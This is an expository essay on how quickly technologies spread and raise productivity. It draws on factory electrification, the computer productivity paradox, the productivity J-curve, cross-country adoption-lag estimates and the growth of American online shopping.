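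David and Wright find another cause in the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States before 1914. The war and then new laws ended this mass immigration, and by the early 1920s the cost of an hour of industrial labour had risen 50 to 70% relative to other prices over a decade. Employers had a strong reason to save labour just as electric power made it easier. They also hired more selectively and tried to keep their workers longer.

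Britain's factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and had about caught up by the end of the 1930s, yet Britain's productivity surge was much smaller. Output per unit of capital rose in every British manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, but total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year, up from 0.6% before the First World War. British industry had lost export markets and was struggling with an overvalued pound. David and Wright also point to schooling, because American employers could recruit from a growing number of high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. A forecaster who knew only how fast factories were electrifying would have expected faster productivity growth than Britain achieved.

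Damron's records follow 714 cotton mills over time, so unlike national totals, they can show whether the factories that electrified were the ones that gained. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, and mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to mills that did not. More capital and energy per worker explained little of the gain, and night shifts and better products did not explain it. But the records show only whether a mill used electricity, not whether it used group drive or unit drive, and David's explanation of the timing depends on that distinction.

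Workers shared the gains unevenly. Electrified factories paid higher average wages, but their best-paid workers gained the most, and labour's share of the value of output fell. Damron attributes this to machines and power taking over some of the work of unskilled labourers. A large part of that work had been moving materials, which by one estimate accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill.

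### General-purpose technologies

The history of electricity helps a forecaster only if other technologies behave the same way. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed a class it might belong to, general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy can use, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. The electric motor met the last condition because it made new kinds of factory worth designing. Such inventions also increase demand for the original technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it.

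This definition explains why the benefits might come late. The user industries have to make their own inventions, and many of these are not worth attempting until the basic technology is cheap and reliable. But its makers have less reason to improve it while it has few uses.

General-purpose technologies have two weaknesses as a reference class. Economists have put so many things on the list, from the waterwheel to lasers and the factory system, that David and Wright suspected history had not been long enough to contain so many revolutions. Scholars also tend to add a technology only after its effects have become obvious. The list therefore omits inventions that looked just as promising but came to little, so forecasters cannot use it to estimate how often a promising technology leads to a surge.

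The technologies also differ from one another. Steam engines replaced water wheels without changing how power travelled through the factory, and owners did not have to redesign their buildings around them. Steam still spread slowly because owners had already invested in water power. Manufacturers adopted it largely because it let them work all year and build away from rivers. According to research that Damron cites, most of the benefit came from larger factories and a greater division of labour.

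### Computers and the productivity paradox

By the 1980s computers were in offices, banks and factories across the United States, but economists found little sign of them in the growth figures. Total factor productivity in the private economy had risen by about 1.4% a year between 1890 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists still call this the Solow paradox or the productivity paradox.

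David replied in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might well have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Computers were conspicuous in 1987 but still a small part of business equipment. Measured by the services they provided, their share was 0.56% in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Electric motors were at a similar stage in factories around 1900.

Other economists blamed the statistics, or thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David partly accepted both explanations. Official price indexes were slow to include new products, whose prices often fall fastest when they first appear, so the statistics understated growth in output. But this error could explain the slowdown only if it got worse over time. The economy had also been shifting towards services, where output is hard to measure, but by one calculation that shift explained only about 12% of the slowdown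 in output per hour.

David also blamed the way firms used personal computers. In the 1970s some offices bought machines designed for a single job, such as producing contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers, which could do many jobs, soon replaced these machines, but workers spent time learning each new program and preparing more elaborate documents. Large firms often kept their central mainframes and used personal computers as terminals. David compared this to group drive, because firms were again paying for new equipment on top of the old without reorganising the work.

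American output per hour grew almost twice as fast between 1995 and 2004 as it had over the previous two decades. This acceleration began within ten years of Solow's remark, so it was wrong to take the remark as proof that computers did not matter.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth slowed again after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In the United States, growth in output per hour returned to roughly its rate before the revival. A temporary surge is compatible with David's argument, since reorganising a factory or an office raises output only once. Productivity growth in American manufacturing also fell after 1929, but only to about 2% a year, well above its rate before the earlier surge.

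In 1999, David and Wright named three changes that might bring another broad rise in productivity: networked hand-held devices, computerised ordering and invoicing between firms, and working from home. They did not predict that the rise would come. Smartphones and online business systems later spread through the rich countries, but productivity growth was weak in those years.

### The productivity J-curve

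*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) builds on the idea that the delay is a period of investment, and models how this distorts the statistics. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment. But if the firm spends the same money on retraining staff, reorganising departments or cleaning up its data, they mostly record a cost and no output, even though the firm has built something valuable.

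Take a firm that uses $100 million of labour and equipment a year and sells goods worth $100 million. For two years it moves a tenth of these resources from making goods to redesigning its work around a new technology. It then goes back to full production with better methods. Suppose the new procedures and skills provide services worth $4 million a year, just as a machine would:

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
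|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold ($ million) | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Unmeasured investment ($ million) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded inputs ($ million) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of the unmeasured asset ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 22%. True productivity stays level during the reorganisation, because the firm produces $90 million of goods and a $10 million asset. It then rises by about 6%, since part of the extra $10 million in sales comes from that asset. On a graph, measured productivity forms a rough J, dipping and then climbing above its starting point. The statistics understate progress in the investment years and overstate it afterwards. If firms eventually invest a steady amount each year, the unrecorded investment and the unrecorded services grow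 together and no longer distort the growth rate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate investment that nobody recorded. Suppose that, across many firms, each extra dollar of computer equipment goes with three dollars of market value. The method attributes most of the two dollars beyond the equipment itself to skills and procedures acquired along with it. This is reasonable if share prices are roughly right. But investors also pay more for a firm that faces little competition, and they sometimes pay too much for any firm with a fashionable technology. The method can wrongly count both premiums as useful investment.

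With this adjustment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the difference came from software. The effects for artificial intelligence were still small.

These two figures also limit what the J-curve can explain. The gap widened by about 0.3% a year between 2004 and 2017, so the correction adds roughly that much to annual growth. But annual growth in American output per hour was more than a percentage point lower than before 2004. Even if the official figures had been perfect until 2004, unmeasured investment in computing could explain less than half of the slowdown. The gap should also close once firms stop building up these assets and start to benefit from them, but it had not begun to close by 2017. Either firms were still investing heavily, decades after they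 first bought computers, or the method was counting something other than investment.

### Is the dynamo a fair comparison?

The economist Jack Triplett objected that computing had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that the older timetable was irrelevant. David answered with estimates that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, and that of electric power by 7.0% a year between 1899 and 1948. He admitted that comparing six years with forty-nine is odd. Between 1892 and 1902, an equally early period in the history of electricity, its price fell by only 1.3% a year. On that comparison Triplett was right, because computing was getting cheaper about six times as fast. But the result again depends on the starting date. David pointed out that the main parts of a general electricity supply came together only around 1902, and that prices fell quickly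 after that.

David's better reply was that price does not set the pace of adoption. If firms are slow because they have to reorganise, cheaper computers will not speed them up much. The adoption figures give this some support. Computers' share of equipment services rose about 33-fold in the thirteen years from 1979 to 1992. The share of factory power supplied by motors on the shop floor rose by the same multiple in the fifteen years after 1899. Computers spread only slightly faster, although their price was falling much more quickly. The two measures differ somewhat, since the computer figures include improvements in quality and the motor figures measure only horsepower. David warned that such a close match is more likely a coincidence than a sign of identical causes.

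Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt doubted that the argument was much use even if it was correct. In their 1997 paper "Waiting for Godot", they accepted that information technology might raise productivity growth in the long run, but complained that nobody could say when the long run would arrive. The transition might continue, with one set of growing pains replacing another. Historical precedents are little help in predicting the date, because they vary so widely that almost any delay would fit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include both the half-century in which British wages stagnated during the Industrial Revolution and the single generation that factories needed to reorganise around electricity.

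David never treated the surge as inevitable. Firms can spend years on methods that turn out to be dead ends, and governments and schools can fail to provide what the new methods need. Allowing for these failures makes his argument more believable as history but harder to refute, because a rise in productivity would count as the investment paying off, and no rise would count as a transition that is incomplete or has gone wrong.

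### What would count against a late surge

The claim that a technology's benefits have not arrived yet is acceptable only if it comes with something to check in the meantime. If the delay is a period of investment, firms that use the technology should be spending money and staff time on training, new procedures and new products. Firms that have bought the technology and changed nothing else, as the owners of the Taftville mill did with their looms, have built no asset that could bring returns later.

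Some firms will finish reorganising years before the rest, and they should pull ahead of similar firms that have not. Damron found such a difference between electrified and other cotton mills while electrification was still under way. If early adopters of another technology had reorganised and still did no better than comparable firms several years later, that would be strong evidence against a surge. Forecasters could have this evidence long before the national figures were available.

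The adoption curve also predicts when the surge should come. With a takeover time of 30 years, a technology needs about 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of its ceiling, and its contribution to growth should peak soon afterwards. Electrification of American factories was at 5% in 1899, which puts the midpoint in 1919, just before their productivity surged. The prediction would fail for a technology if, ten years after its midpoint, productivity in the industries using it had still not accelerated, even though firms had stopped increasing their spending on complementary change.

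The predicted date is only as accurate as the estimated ceiling, which early data cannot determine. Someone who expects a surge can always raise the estimate, which moves the midpoint further into the future. A forecaster therefore has to write down the ceiling in advance and measure how much work the technology does rather than how many firms own it. Counting firms would class a mill as fully electrified even if it only used one motor to turn its old shafts.

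## The case for faster change: shorter adoption lags

Some economists argue that adoption lags have become much shorter since electric motors, railways and nuclear reactors began to spread, all more than half a century ago. If they are right, a forecaster who bases a timetable on the electrification of factories will expect change too late. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that deals with patents and copyright, gives the popular version of this view in the foreword to its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). It contrasts the telegraph, which appeared in the 1840s and took decades to spread around the world, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in a month.

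Two examples cannot establish a trend, especially when telegraph companies had to string wires across continents and ChatGPT's users already had a computer or phone and an internet connection. Adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, are better evidence. Economists have estimated them for about thirty technologies over two centuries, and the estimates are shorter for newer inventions. But for most countries they have to infer the arrival date, and part of the apparent acceleration comes from how they infer it.

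### Inferring an arrival date

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using yearly totals such as the tonnage of a country's steamships or the number of its cars. Some of these records begin long after the technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from the way growth slows down.

Their model treats a technology as a stream of improved versions. A country that has only a few versions gains a lot from each new one, while a country that has hundreds gains little from one more. Use therefore grows fast just after arrival and later settles to a steadier pace. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, an earlier draft of the same paper, give the full equation. With the income terms gathered together, it is

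ln(use) = a + income terms + g × t + b × ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year and T is the year of arrival. The constant a sets the general level of use in that country, and g is a steady trend that all countries share. The last term bends the curve by adding b/(t − T) to the yearly growth rate, which is large soon after arrival and small decades later.

Suppose that b is 1 and that the technology was invented in 1900. In 1960, after allowing for income and the shared trend, use is growing by 10% a year in one country and by 2% in another. In the first country, 1/(t − T) is 0.10, so the technology arrived in 1950, an adoption lag of 50 years. In the second, 1/(t − T) is 0.02, so it arrived in 1910, a lag of 10 years. Use is growing faster in the country with the longer lag because that country is still on the steep part of the curve.

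Comin and Hobijn estimated g and b from American data and assumed that they were the same everywhere. For steam and motor ships, this gave arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They measured the lags from an American steamboat patent of 1788, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years. Japan's date is later than Argentina's, even though its fleet was larger, because its tonnage was growing more steeply. The dates are those that best fit each curve, and they may differ from the year the first steamship actually arrived. The equation fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet.

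The method failed for about a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 and rejected the rest, mostly because the estimated arrival was more than ten years before the technology's invention. Some records were too erratic to show growth in use slowing. In some African countries, growth sped up instead, after decolonisation or a civil war. Other records began so late that the curve was already almost straight.

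In the published version, Comin and Hobijn put the average adoption lag at 45 years. The draft, which gives more detail on the trend, put it at 47. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so lags began to shorten long before digital technology.

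Comin and Hobijn remarked that this trend "cannot go on forever". In later estimates, the average lag for the internet, dated to 1983, is about six years. If the lag kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from there, it would reach zero for technologies invented around 1997.

### Early arrival and heavy use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 42 years. They also measured how intensively each country used each technology, since a technology can arrive early and still be rare decades later. On a graph, a longer adoption lag moves a country's curve to the right, and lower intensity moves it down.

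After adjusting for income and for how late each technology arrived, they found that non-Western countries used the average technology 47% as intensively as a group of seventeen countries, mostly Western but including Japan. The figure was about 83% for cotton spindles, 55% for personal computers and 27% for cars.

Over time, the gap in arrival dates between the West and other countries narrowed, but the gap in intensity of use widened. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 1.1% shorter outside the West and 0.8% shorter within it, while intensity of use outside the West fell by 0.5% relative to the West. A technology invented in 1950 therefore reached non-Western countries much sooner after its invention than one invented in 1850, but their intensity of use relative to the West was about 40% lower than for the older technology.

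*World Technology Usage Lags* by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) measures the gap in years, by finding when the United States last used as much of a technology per person as another country did. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its use was 41 years behind, although electricity was hardly new there. Spain in 2002 was 13 years behind in personal computers. In 1970, countries more than fifty years behind in electricity produced too little to keep one 60-watt bulb burning for each inhabitant.

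Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a growth model, it reproduced about three-quarters of this widening. When they let lags shorten but held the gap in intensity at its early level, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. The simulation assumes that 25 technologies can represent all technologies, and it does not explain why poorer countries used them less. Still, it suggests that earlier arrival alone would have brought these countries a much larger gain than they got.

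### The 2026 estimates

Fink and colleagues, economists at WIPO, brought these estimates closer to the present. They added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), which made 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years. These are some of their results, with the event that starts each clock:

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Countries | Average lag (years) |
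|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788: American steamboat patent | 38 | 119 |
| Railway freight | 1825: first regular rail service | 38 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882: commercial power station in New York | 73 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885: Gottlieb Daimler's petrol vehicle | 60 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954: silicon cell at Bell Labs | 35 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973: first call from a portable phone | 71 | 14 |
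| Personal computers | 1973: first computer with a microprocessor | 63 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973: General Motors prototype | 21 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978: large turbine at Tvind, Denmark | 32 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983: adoption of its basic protocols | 43 | 6 |
| 2G | 1991: public launch in Finland | 23 | 8 |
| 3G | 2001: public launch in Japan | 43 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009: public launch in Norway | 32 | 2 |

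Fink and colleagues summarise the trend as a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match their detailed results, in which only 3G and 4G date from after 2000 and together average about five years. It probably describes all the technologies from 1950 onwards, which average about 16.5 years. Those from before 1950 average about 55.

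Across all 31 technologies, adoption lags were about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, a fall of about two-thirds over a century. The lags fell by 1.2% a year in developing economies and 0.7% in advanced ones. For the three post-1990 technologies, the rate was 5.7% a year, which would halve the lag every twelve years.

WIPO attributes the speed of recent digital products mainly to existing networks, which had also helped the web to spread. ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its release, whereas electric cars need charging stations that somebody has to build. WIPO also mentions faster news of inventions, better-trained users and helpful regulation, but the argument about networks leads to the clearest prediction, which is that products that need no new network should spread quickly, while those that need one should still spread slowly.

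### What the mobile networks measure

The evidence for a dramatic acceleration after 1990 comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. The average adoption lag fell from eight years for 2G to seven for 3G, or about 1.3% a year, which is close to the rate over the past two centuries. It then fell to two years for 4G, which therefore accounts for nearly all the apparent acceleration. The estimate for advanced economies uses just twelve observations, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it.

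The figures for mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including any who have no phone or cannot afford data. They show how fast operators built masts and installed new equipment, whereas the figures for mobile phones count users and those for electricity measure the power generated.

This also weakens their finding that the gap in intensity of use has begun to close. They estimate that developing economies use the average technology 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but the figures for 2G, 3G and 4G are 110%, 98% and 135%. Because the method adjusts for income, the 4G figure does not mean that a larger share of people in poor countries can get a signal. Nor does it mean that they use their phones more. Poor countries may be catching up in the use of mobile services, but coverage data cannot show whether they are. Coverage was also far from equal for the newest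 generation. WIPO reports that 5G networks reached 12% of Africans and 74% of Europeans in 2023.

### Why recent inventions cannot show long lags

A researcher can measure only the lags that have already ended. Suppose a technology reaches four countries 4, 8, 20 and 40 years after its invention, so the true average lag is 18 years. If it was invented in 1883, a researcher with data up to 2003 sees all four arrivals and gets the correct average. If it was invented in 1983, the same researcher cannot see the 2023 arrival, and must also drop the country it reached in 2003, whose record is too short to show an adoption curve. The two remaining lags average six years. The lag seems to have fallen by two-thirds, although the technology spread at the same pace both times.

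Truncation shortens Comin and Hobijn's estimate of the average internet adoption lag, because their sample excludes countries that adopted late. Their data end in 2003, and they required more than ten yearly observations for each country, so a country's internet record had to begin by 1993. Their equation also contains ln(t − T), where T is the year the technology arrived, and this term is defined only if T comes before the first observation. Since they dated the start of the internet to 1983, no country could have a lag of more than ten years. A country that went online in 1998 would have raised the average, but it could not be in the sample. When Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise, 99% of the internet lags were no longer than ten years.

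The limit is even tighter for 4G. The records begin in 2012 and lags are measured from 2009, so a country with a full record cannot have a lag of more than three years. The middle estimate is exactly three years. Anyone could have predicted an average of about two or three years from these dates alone, without knowing how fast 4G spread.

Late records can also make a technology look slow. The average and median lags for electric cars are both 37 years, mostly because the International Energy Agency's data begin in 2010, 37 years after the General Motors prototype. Tractors, an older technology, seem to have the same problem. At least half the countries have a lag of 69 years, which puts the tractor's arrival in 1961 in all of them. It is unlikely that so many countries began using tractors in the same year, and more likely that their records begin then.

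One remedy is to measure the share of all countries that had a technology within, say, ten years of its invention. Countries that adopted it later would count as not yet having it instead of disappearing from the sample. Economists could then compare the telephone and 4G fairly, but they would need reliable arrival dates for many more countries than they have now.

### Where the clock starts

As with hybrid corn, the choice of start date affects these estimates. Comin and Mestieri date synthetic fibre to 1931 and find an average lag of 29 years, while Fink and colleagues date it to 1924 and find 37. Seven of the eight extra years come from the earlier start date, because both groups put the typical arrival at around 1960.

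Fink and colleagues measure the lags for 2G, 3G and 4G from when the public could first buy the service, which is innovation in Schumpeter's terms. They measure the lag for solar power from a laboratory cell and the lag for electric cars from a prototype that was not for sale, both of which are inventions. The interval between invention and innovation is typically fifteen to forty years, which could by itself explain much of the difference between 4G and solar power.

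Any single start date for electric cars is hard to defend. The lag is about 110 years if we count from around 1900, when motorists were already buying them, but close to zero if we count from around 2010, when the first mass-produced models with modern batteries went on sale. The comparison between the telegraph and ChatGPT has the same flaw, because it counts from ChatGPT's release as a finished product and omits the decades of research behind it.

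Many of the estimates are also weak. Only 57% of the 2,233 country-technology pairs passed Fink and colleagues' quality tests. The share was 39% for the three mobile networks, and for 2G only 23 of 110 estimates passed. Among older technologies, estimates for the telephone passed in 49 of 139 countries and those for fertiliser in 20 of 117, while those for personal computers passed in 63 of 64.

One test accepts arrival dates up to ten years before the invention. That margin of error is reasonable for a railway with a lag of 75 years but too wide for a network with a lag of two. Comin and Mestieri used a narrower margin for recent inventions, about five years for one from 2000. The other test requires a lag to be statistically significant. Very short lags are hard to distinguish from zero, so this test may remove some of the fastest arrivals, which probably weakens the case for acceleration.

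### Late-developing countries

Average lags can shorten even if no technology spreads any faster. A country that began to industrialise in 1960 and adopted everything available that year would have a lag of 135 years for railways, 78 for electricity and 10 for the oxygen furnace, a steelmaking method invented in 1950. On a graph, these lags would look like a sharp acceleration, even though the country adopted all three at the same time.

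Adoption lags have shortened much faster in developing economies than in advanced economies, which industrialised early. Comin and Hobijn found that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often received technologies from before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but received newer ones about as quickly as rich countries. Sub-Saharan Africa got the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the most recent technologies only one or two years later.

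The change is real and important for people in those countries, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the next technology will spread through a country that already has the latest equipment. The rate for advanced economies, where lags have halved in about a century, is more relevant, though it is also affected by truncation. Among the quickest tenth of countries, cars arrived within 12 years of their invention and personal computers within 11.

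### Faster spread within countries

Adoption lags end when a technology arrives, so they do not show how long it then takes to become common. Greene, Gidden and two colleagues (2026) measured that second interval in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* by fitting S-curves to the national records of more than a hundred technologies. The typical takeover time fell from 44 years for the oldest technology, first sold in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, first sold in 2011.

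Shorter takeover times are stronger evidence of acceleration than shorter adoption lags, because a late start does not lengthen a takeover time. Small, cheap, simple and standardised products also spread faster, as did those that wore out quickly or did not have to replace an older technology. Newer technologies still spread faster when Greene and colleagues held size, material use and working life constant, one at a time. These controls test whether newer technologies are faster only because more of them are small or short-lived.

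Truncation may exaggerate this speed-up too. Greene and colleagues kept only the 1,750 of their 5,990 records that gave a good enough fit. A technology that had 1% of its market in 2000 and a takeover time of 40 years would have reached only about 10% by 2022, too early on the curve to estimate its ceiling. Slow technologies from recent decades are therefore more likely to be missing than slow ones from the nineteenth century. The researchers also warn that statistics offices now track even minor products, whereas the older technologies in the records may be the more complex and radical ones. No combination of characteristics they tried explained more than 32% of the differences in speed.

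### Add-ons and new systems

If WIPO is right about networks, digital add-ons should have short adoption lags, while new systems should still take decades. An add-on is useful to its first buyer because everything else it needs is already in place. A new system is of little use until other people have built the infrastructure it depends on, such as a grid or a chain of charging stations.

At first sight, the averages fit this prediction. In Fink and colleagues' estimates, the six digital technologies (mobile phones, personal computers, the internet and the three mobile networks) have an average lag of about ten years. Solar and wind power average about 40 years, almost the same as all technologies since 1779. A general acceleration should have shortened the lags for solar and wind too, but a forecaster using the two-century average would have been nearly right about them.

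Short lags are not confined to digital products. The oxygen furnace took 14 years on average to reach a country, compared with 48 for the electric arc furnace of 1907 and 66 for the steelmaking methods of the 1850s. The data could have recorded a lag of about 43 years, but almost none was longer than 27, so truncation cannot explain the difference. Part of the fall reflects countries that industrialised late. But the furnace was also an add-on that steel companies could use with their existing ore supplies, rolling mills and customers. Kidney transplants took 14 years and heart surgery 13, and surgeons performed both in existing hospitals.

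Other technologies fit this pattern less well. Mobile phones needed a new network of masts, yet their average lag was only 14 years. Their first users could call anyone with an ordinary telephone, so the new network was useful long before it was complete. Solar panels can feed an existing grid, yet they took 56 years. The cells of 1954 were far too expensive for general use, and engineers needed decades to make them cheap, later with help from government policy.

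The split is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on when a product becomes good and cheap enough to use, and on what else it needs to work. A forecaster can judge both by listing what a buyer would still have to wait for. The list may be empty for a new phone app, but for an electric car in 2010 it included chargers, cheaper batteries and mechanics who could repair it, each from a different supplier.

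Even an add-on that spreads quickly can take a long time to reach the market. Genetically modified cotton grows in the same fields as ordinary cotton and needs no new network. WIPO reports that it covered 80% of the cotton land in the United States in roughly ten years, and in South Africa in five, partly because South Africa had simplified its approvals. But genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to approval. Counted from discovery, the change in the United States took about 26 years. By this count it was no faster than hybrid corn, which took 22 years to get from a practical way of producing seed to 90% of Iowa's corn acreage, although Iowa was the quickest state and the two start dates are not quite equivalent.

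## How online shopping became established

Online shopping had many of the advantages of an add-on. When the first large web shops opened in the mid-1990s, Americans already had credit cards, telephone lines, parcel services and a century of experience with mail-order catalogues. Even so, online sales took nineteen years to grow from 1% of American retail sales to 11%. Official statistics cover almost all of that period, so they help show what took so long. Earlier attempts at electronic shopping had worked on a smaller scale.

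### Orders before the web

Companies ordered goods by computer long before households did. In the 1960s some large firms began to replace paper orders and invoices with messages between computers, a practice later called electronic data interchange (EDI). At first each pair of firms had to agree on its own format. In 1968 American transport companies set up a committee to write common formats, and it published its first standards in 1975.

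By 2000 American manufacturers took 18.4% of their orders by value over computer networks, according to the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2000*. Makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment, who had used electronic data interchange (EDI) for longest, took 46%. Little of this trade used the web. Among the factories that answered the survey, those relying mainly on EDI made two-thirds of the electronic sales and those relying mainly on the internet made 5%. The Bureau estimated that 94% of all American e-commerce was between firms. EDI suited firms that traded regularly, shipped goods in bulk and settled their accounts later, but it did not help shops sell single items to customers they didn't know.

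In 1979 the English inventor Michael Aldrich used a telephone line to connect a modified television to a computer that could process orders. His employer, Redifon Computers, sold the system mainly to businesses, including tour operators and car makers. In 1984 Jane Snowball, a pensioner in Gateshead, used it to order groceries from her local Tesco supermarket. But few households had the equipment, so few shops had a reason to sell this way, which left households with little reason to get the equipment.

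The French telephone administration broke this deadlock in 1982 by starting to offer subscribers a free terminal, the Minitel, in place of a printed telephone directory. The Minitel had a small screen and keyboard. The administration also solved the payment problem by adding charges for many services to the telephone bill and passing part of the money to the supplier. Millions of French households used the Minitel to look up numbers, book trains and order from catalogues, until the network closed in 2012. No comparable organisation supplied American households with terminals, a network and billing together, as the French administration had, so separate companies had to supply the pieces of online shopping one at a time.

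### What the web shops still needed

Card payment looked like the most serious obstacle, because anyone who intercepted an unencrypted message could read the card number in it. Programmers removed the technical part of this obstacle within about a year. In August 1994 a small company called NetMarket sold a compact disc to a customer who paid with an encrypted card number, and Netscape built encryption into its web browser over the following months. Amazon opened in July 1995 and the auction site that became eBay in September. Other pieces were much older, or took much longer:

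| What online shops needed | Who supplied it, and when |
|---|---|
| Card security | Congress limited cardholders' losses from fraud to $50 in 1970; Netscape encrypted web payments in 1994–95; the card companies agreed on common security rules in 2004 |
| Trust in unknown sellers | eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other from 1996; PayPal made it easy for individuals to take payments from 1999 |
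| Easy returns | Mail-order firms had long accepted returns; the shoe shop Zappos, founded in 1999, paid the postage both ways |
| Warehouses for small orders | Amazon expanded from one warehouse to two large ones in 1997, then built many more; it bought a maker of warehouse robots in 2012 |
| Last-mile delivery | The US Post Office introduced parcel post in 1913; UPS served every address in the 48 adjoining states by 1975; Amazon built its own delivery network in the 2010s |
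| Valid electronic signatures | Congress, in 2000 |
| Settled sales-tax rules | The Supreme Court, in 2018 |
| Fast, constant internet access | Telephone and cable companies had brought broadband to about half of American adults' homes by 2007; about half of adults had smartphones by 2013 |

The two legal changes had little effect on how fast online shopping grew. Electronic signatures matter for loans and insurance, but nobody has to sign a contract to buy a book, and Amazon sold $1.6 billion of goods in 1999 without the new law. The delay in changing sales tax rules helped online sellers. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that a state could not make a company collect its sales tax unless the company had a physical presence there. Customers were supposed to pay the tax themselves but seldom did, so many web shops could undercut local stores. Nextgov's *Numbers show reality of e-sales*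 (2000) describes state and city leaders as torn over whether to end this advantage. After the Court dropped that rule in 2018, online sales kept growing at nearly the same pace, partly because Amazon was already collecting the tax.

Warehouses and delivery networks took much longer to build, because a company had to repeat the work in each region and needed many orders to pay for it. Parcel firms could already reach every home in 1995, but delivery often took a week and cost too much to make sense for a cheap item. Quick, cheap delivery requires stock near the customer and vans with many stops close together. A company can afford these only when many people nearby are ordering, but many people don't order until delivery is quick and cheap.

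In the late 1990s investors paid to speed up this circle. *Online sales on the rise* (Richtmyer, 2000) quotes a forecaster at the research firm Jupiter Communications who thought that heavy advertising had produced "an almost artificial jump" in shopping. Then the money ran out. By August 2001 an index of e-commerce shares had fallen by almost 80% from its peak (eMarketer, *eCommerce*, 2001), and eToys, Pets.com, Kozmo and Webvan had closed. Online sales still grew, but more slowly. They nearly doubled in 2000, and in the first quarter of 2001 they were 38% higher than a year before.

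### Webvan and its successors

Webvan began delivering groceries around San Francisco in June 1999. A month later it hired the engineering company Bechtel to build 26 automated warehouses for about $1 billion, before anyone knew how many people in the first city would order. Its warehouses ran far below capacity, and it shut down in July 2001 after losing about $800 million.

A simplified example shows why the order of construction mattered. Suppose a grocer makes $20 on each order before the cost of collecting the items. A warehouse costs $30,000 a day to run however busy it is. The alternative is to pay people $12 an order to take the items off the shelves of an existing supermarket. With n orders a day, the two methods earn

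warehouse: 20n − 30,000

supermarket: 8n

At 1,000 orders a day, the warehouse loses $10,000 and the supermarket method makes $8,000. The warehouse breaks even at 1,500 orders and becomes more profitable than the supermarket method only above 2,500. Webvan started with the warehouse method and had to pay for it while order volume was low.

Most of the services that lasted began by filling orders from existing shops. Tesco's staff filled online orders from the shelves of its own stores in the late 1990s. Peapod, an American grocer that began the same way in 1989, nearly failed in 2000, but the Dutch supermarket company Ahold rescued it with $20 million in credit, according to Wharton Magazine. Instacart, founded in 2012, sent shoppers to other companies' supermarkets and recruited those shoppers through a smartphone app, a technology that was not available to Webvan.

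The idea behind Webvan's warehouses was workable. The British grocer Ocado started in 2002 with a large automated warehouse near London and delivered to a dense population, but it did not report its first annual profit until 2014. A former Webvan manager founded the robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, and another led Amazon's grocery service, which opened in a single city, Seattle, in 2007. Webvan's successors needed years, partly to improve the technology and partly to find a sequence of steps in which each step could pay for most of the next.

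### The American figures

Before the Census Bureau began counting online sales, estimates of how much Americans bought online in 1999 ranged from $3.9 billion to $36 billion, as the marketing professor Joel Steckel points out in NYU Stern's *Forecasting Online Shopping*. The Bureau's first figure, published in March 2000, put online sales for the last quarter of 1999 at $5.3 billion, or 0.6% of retail sales.

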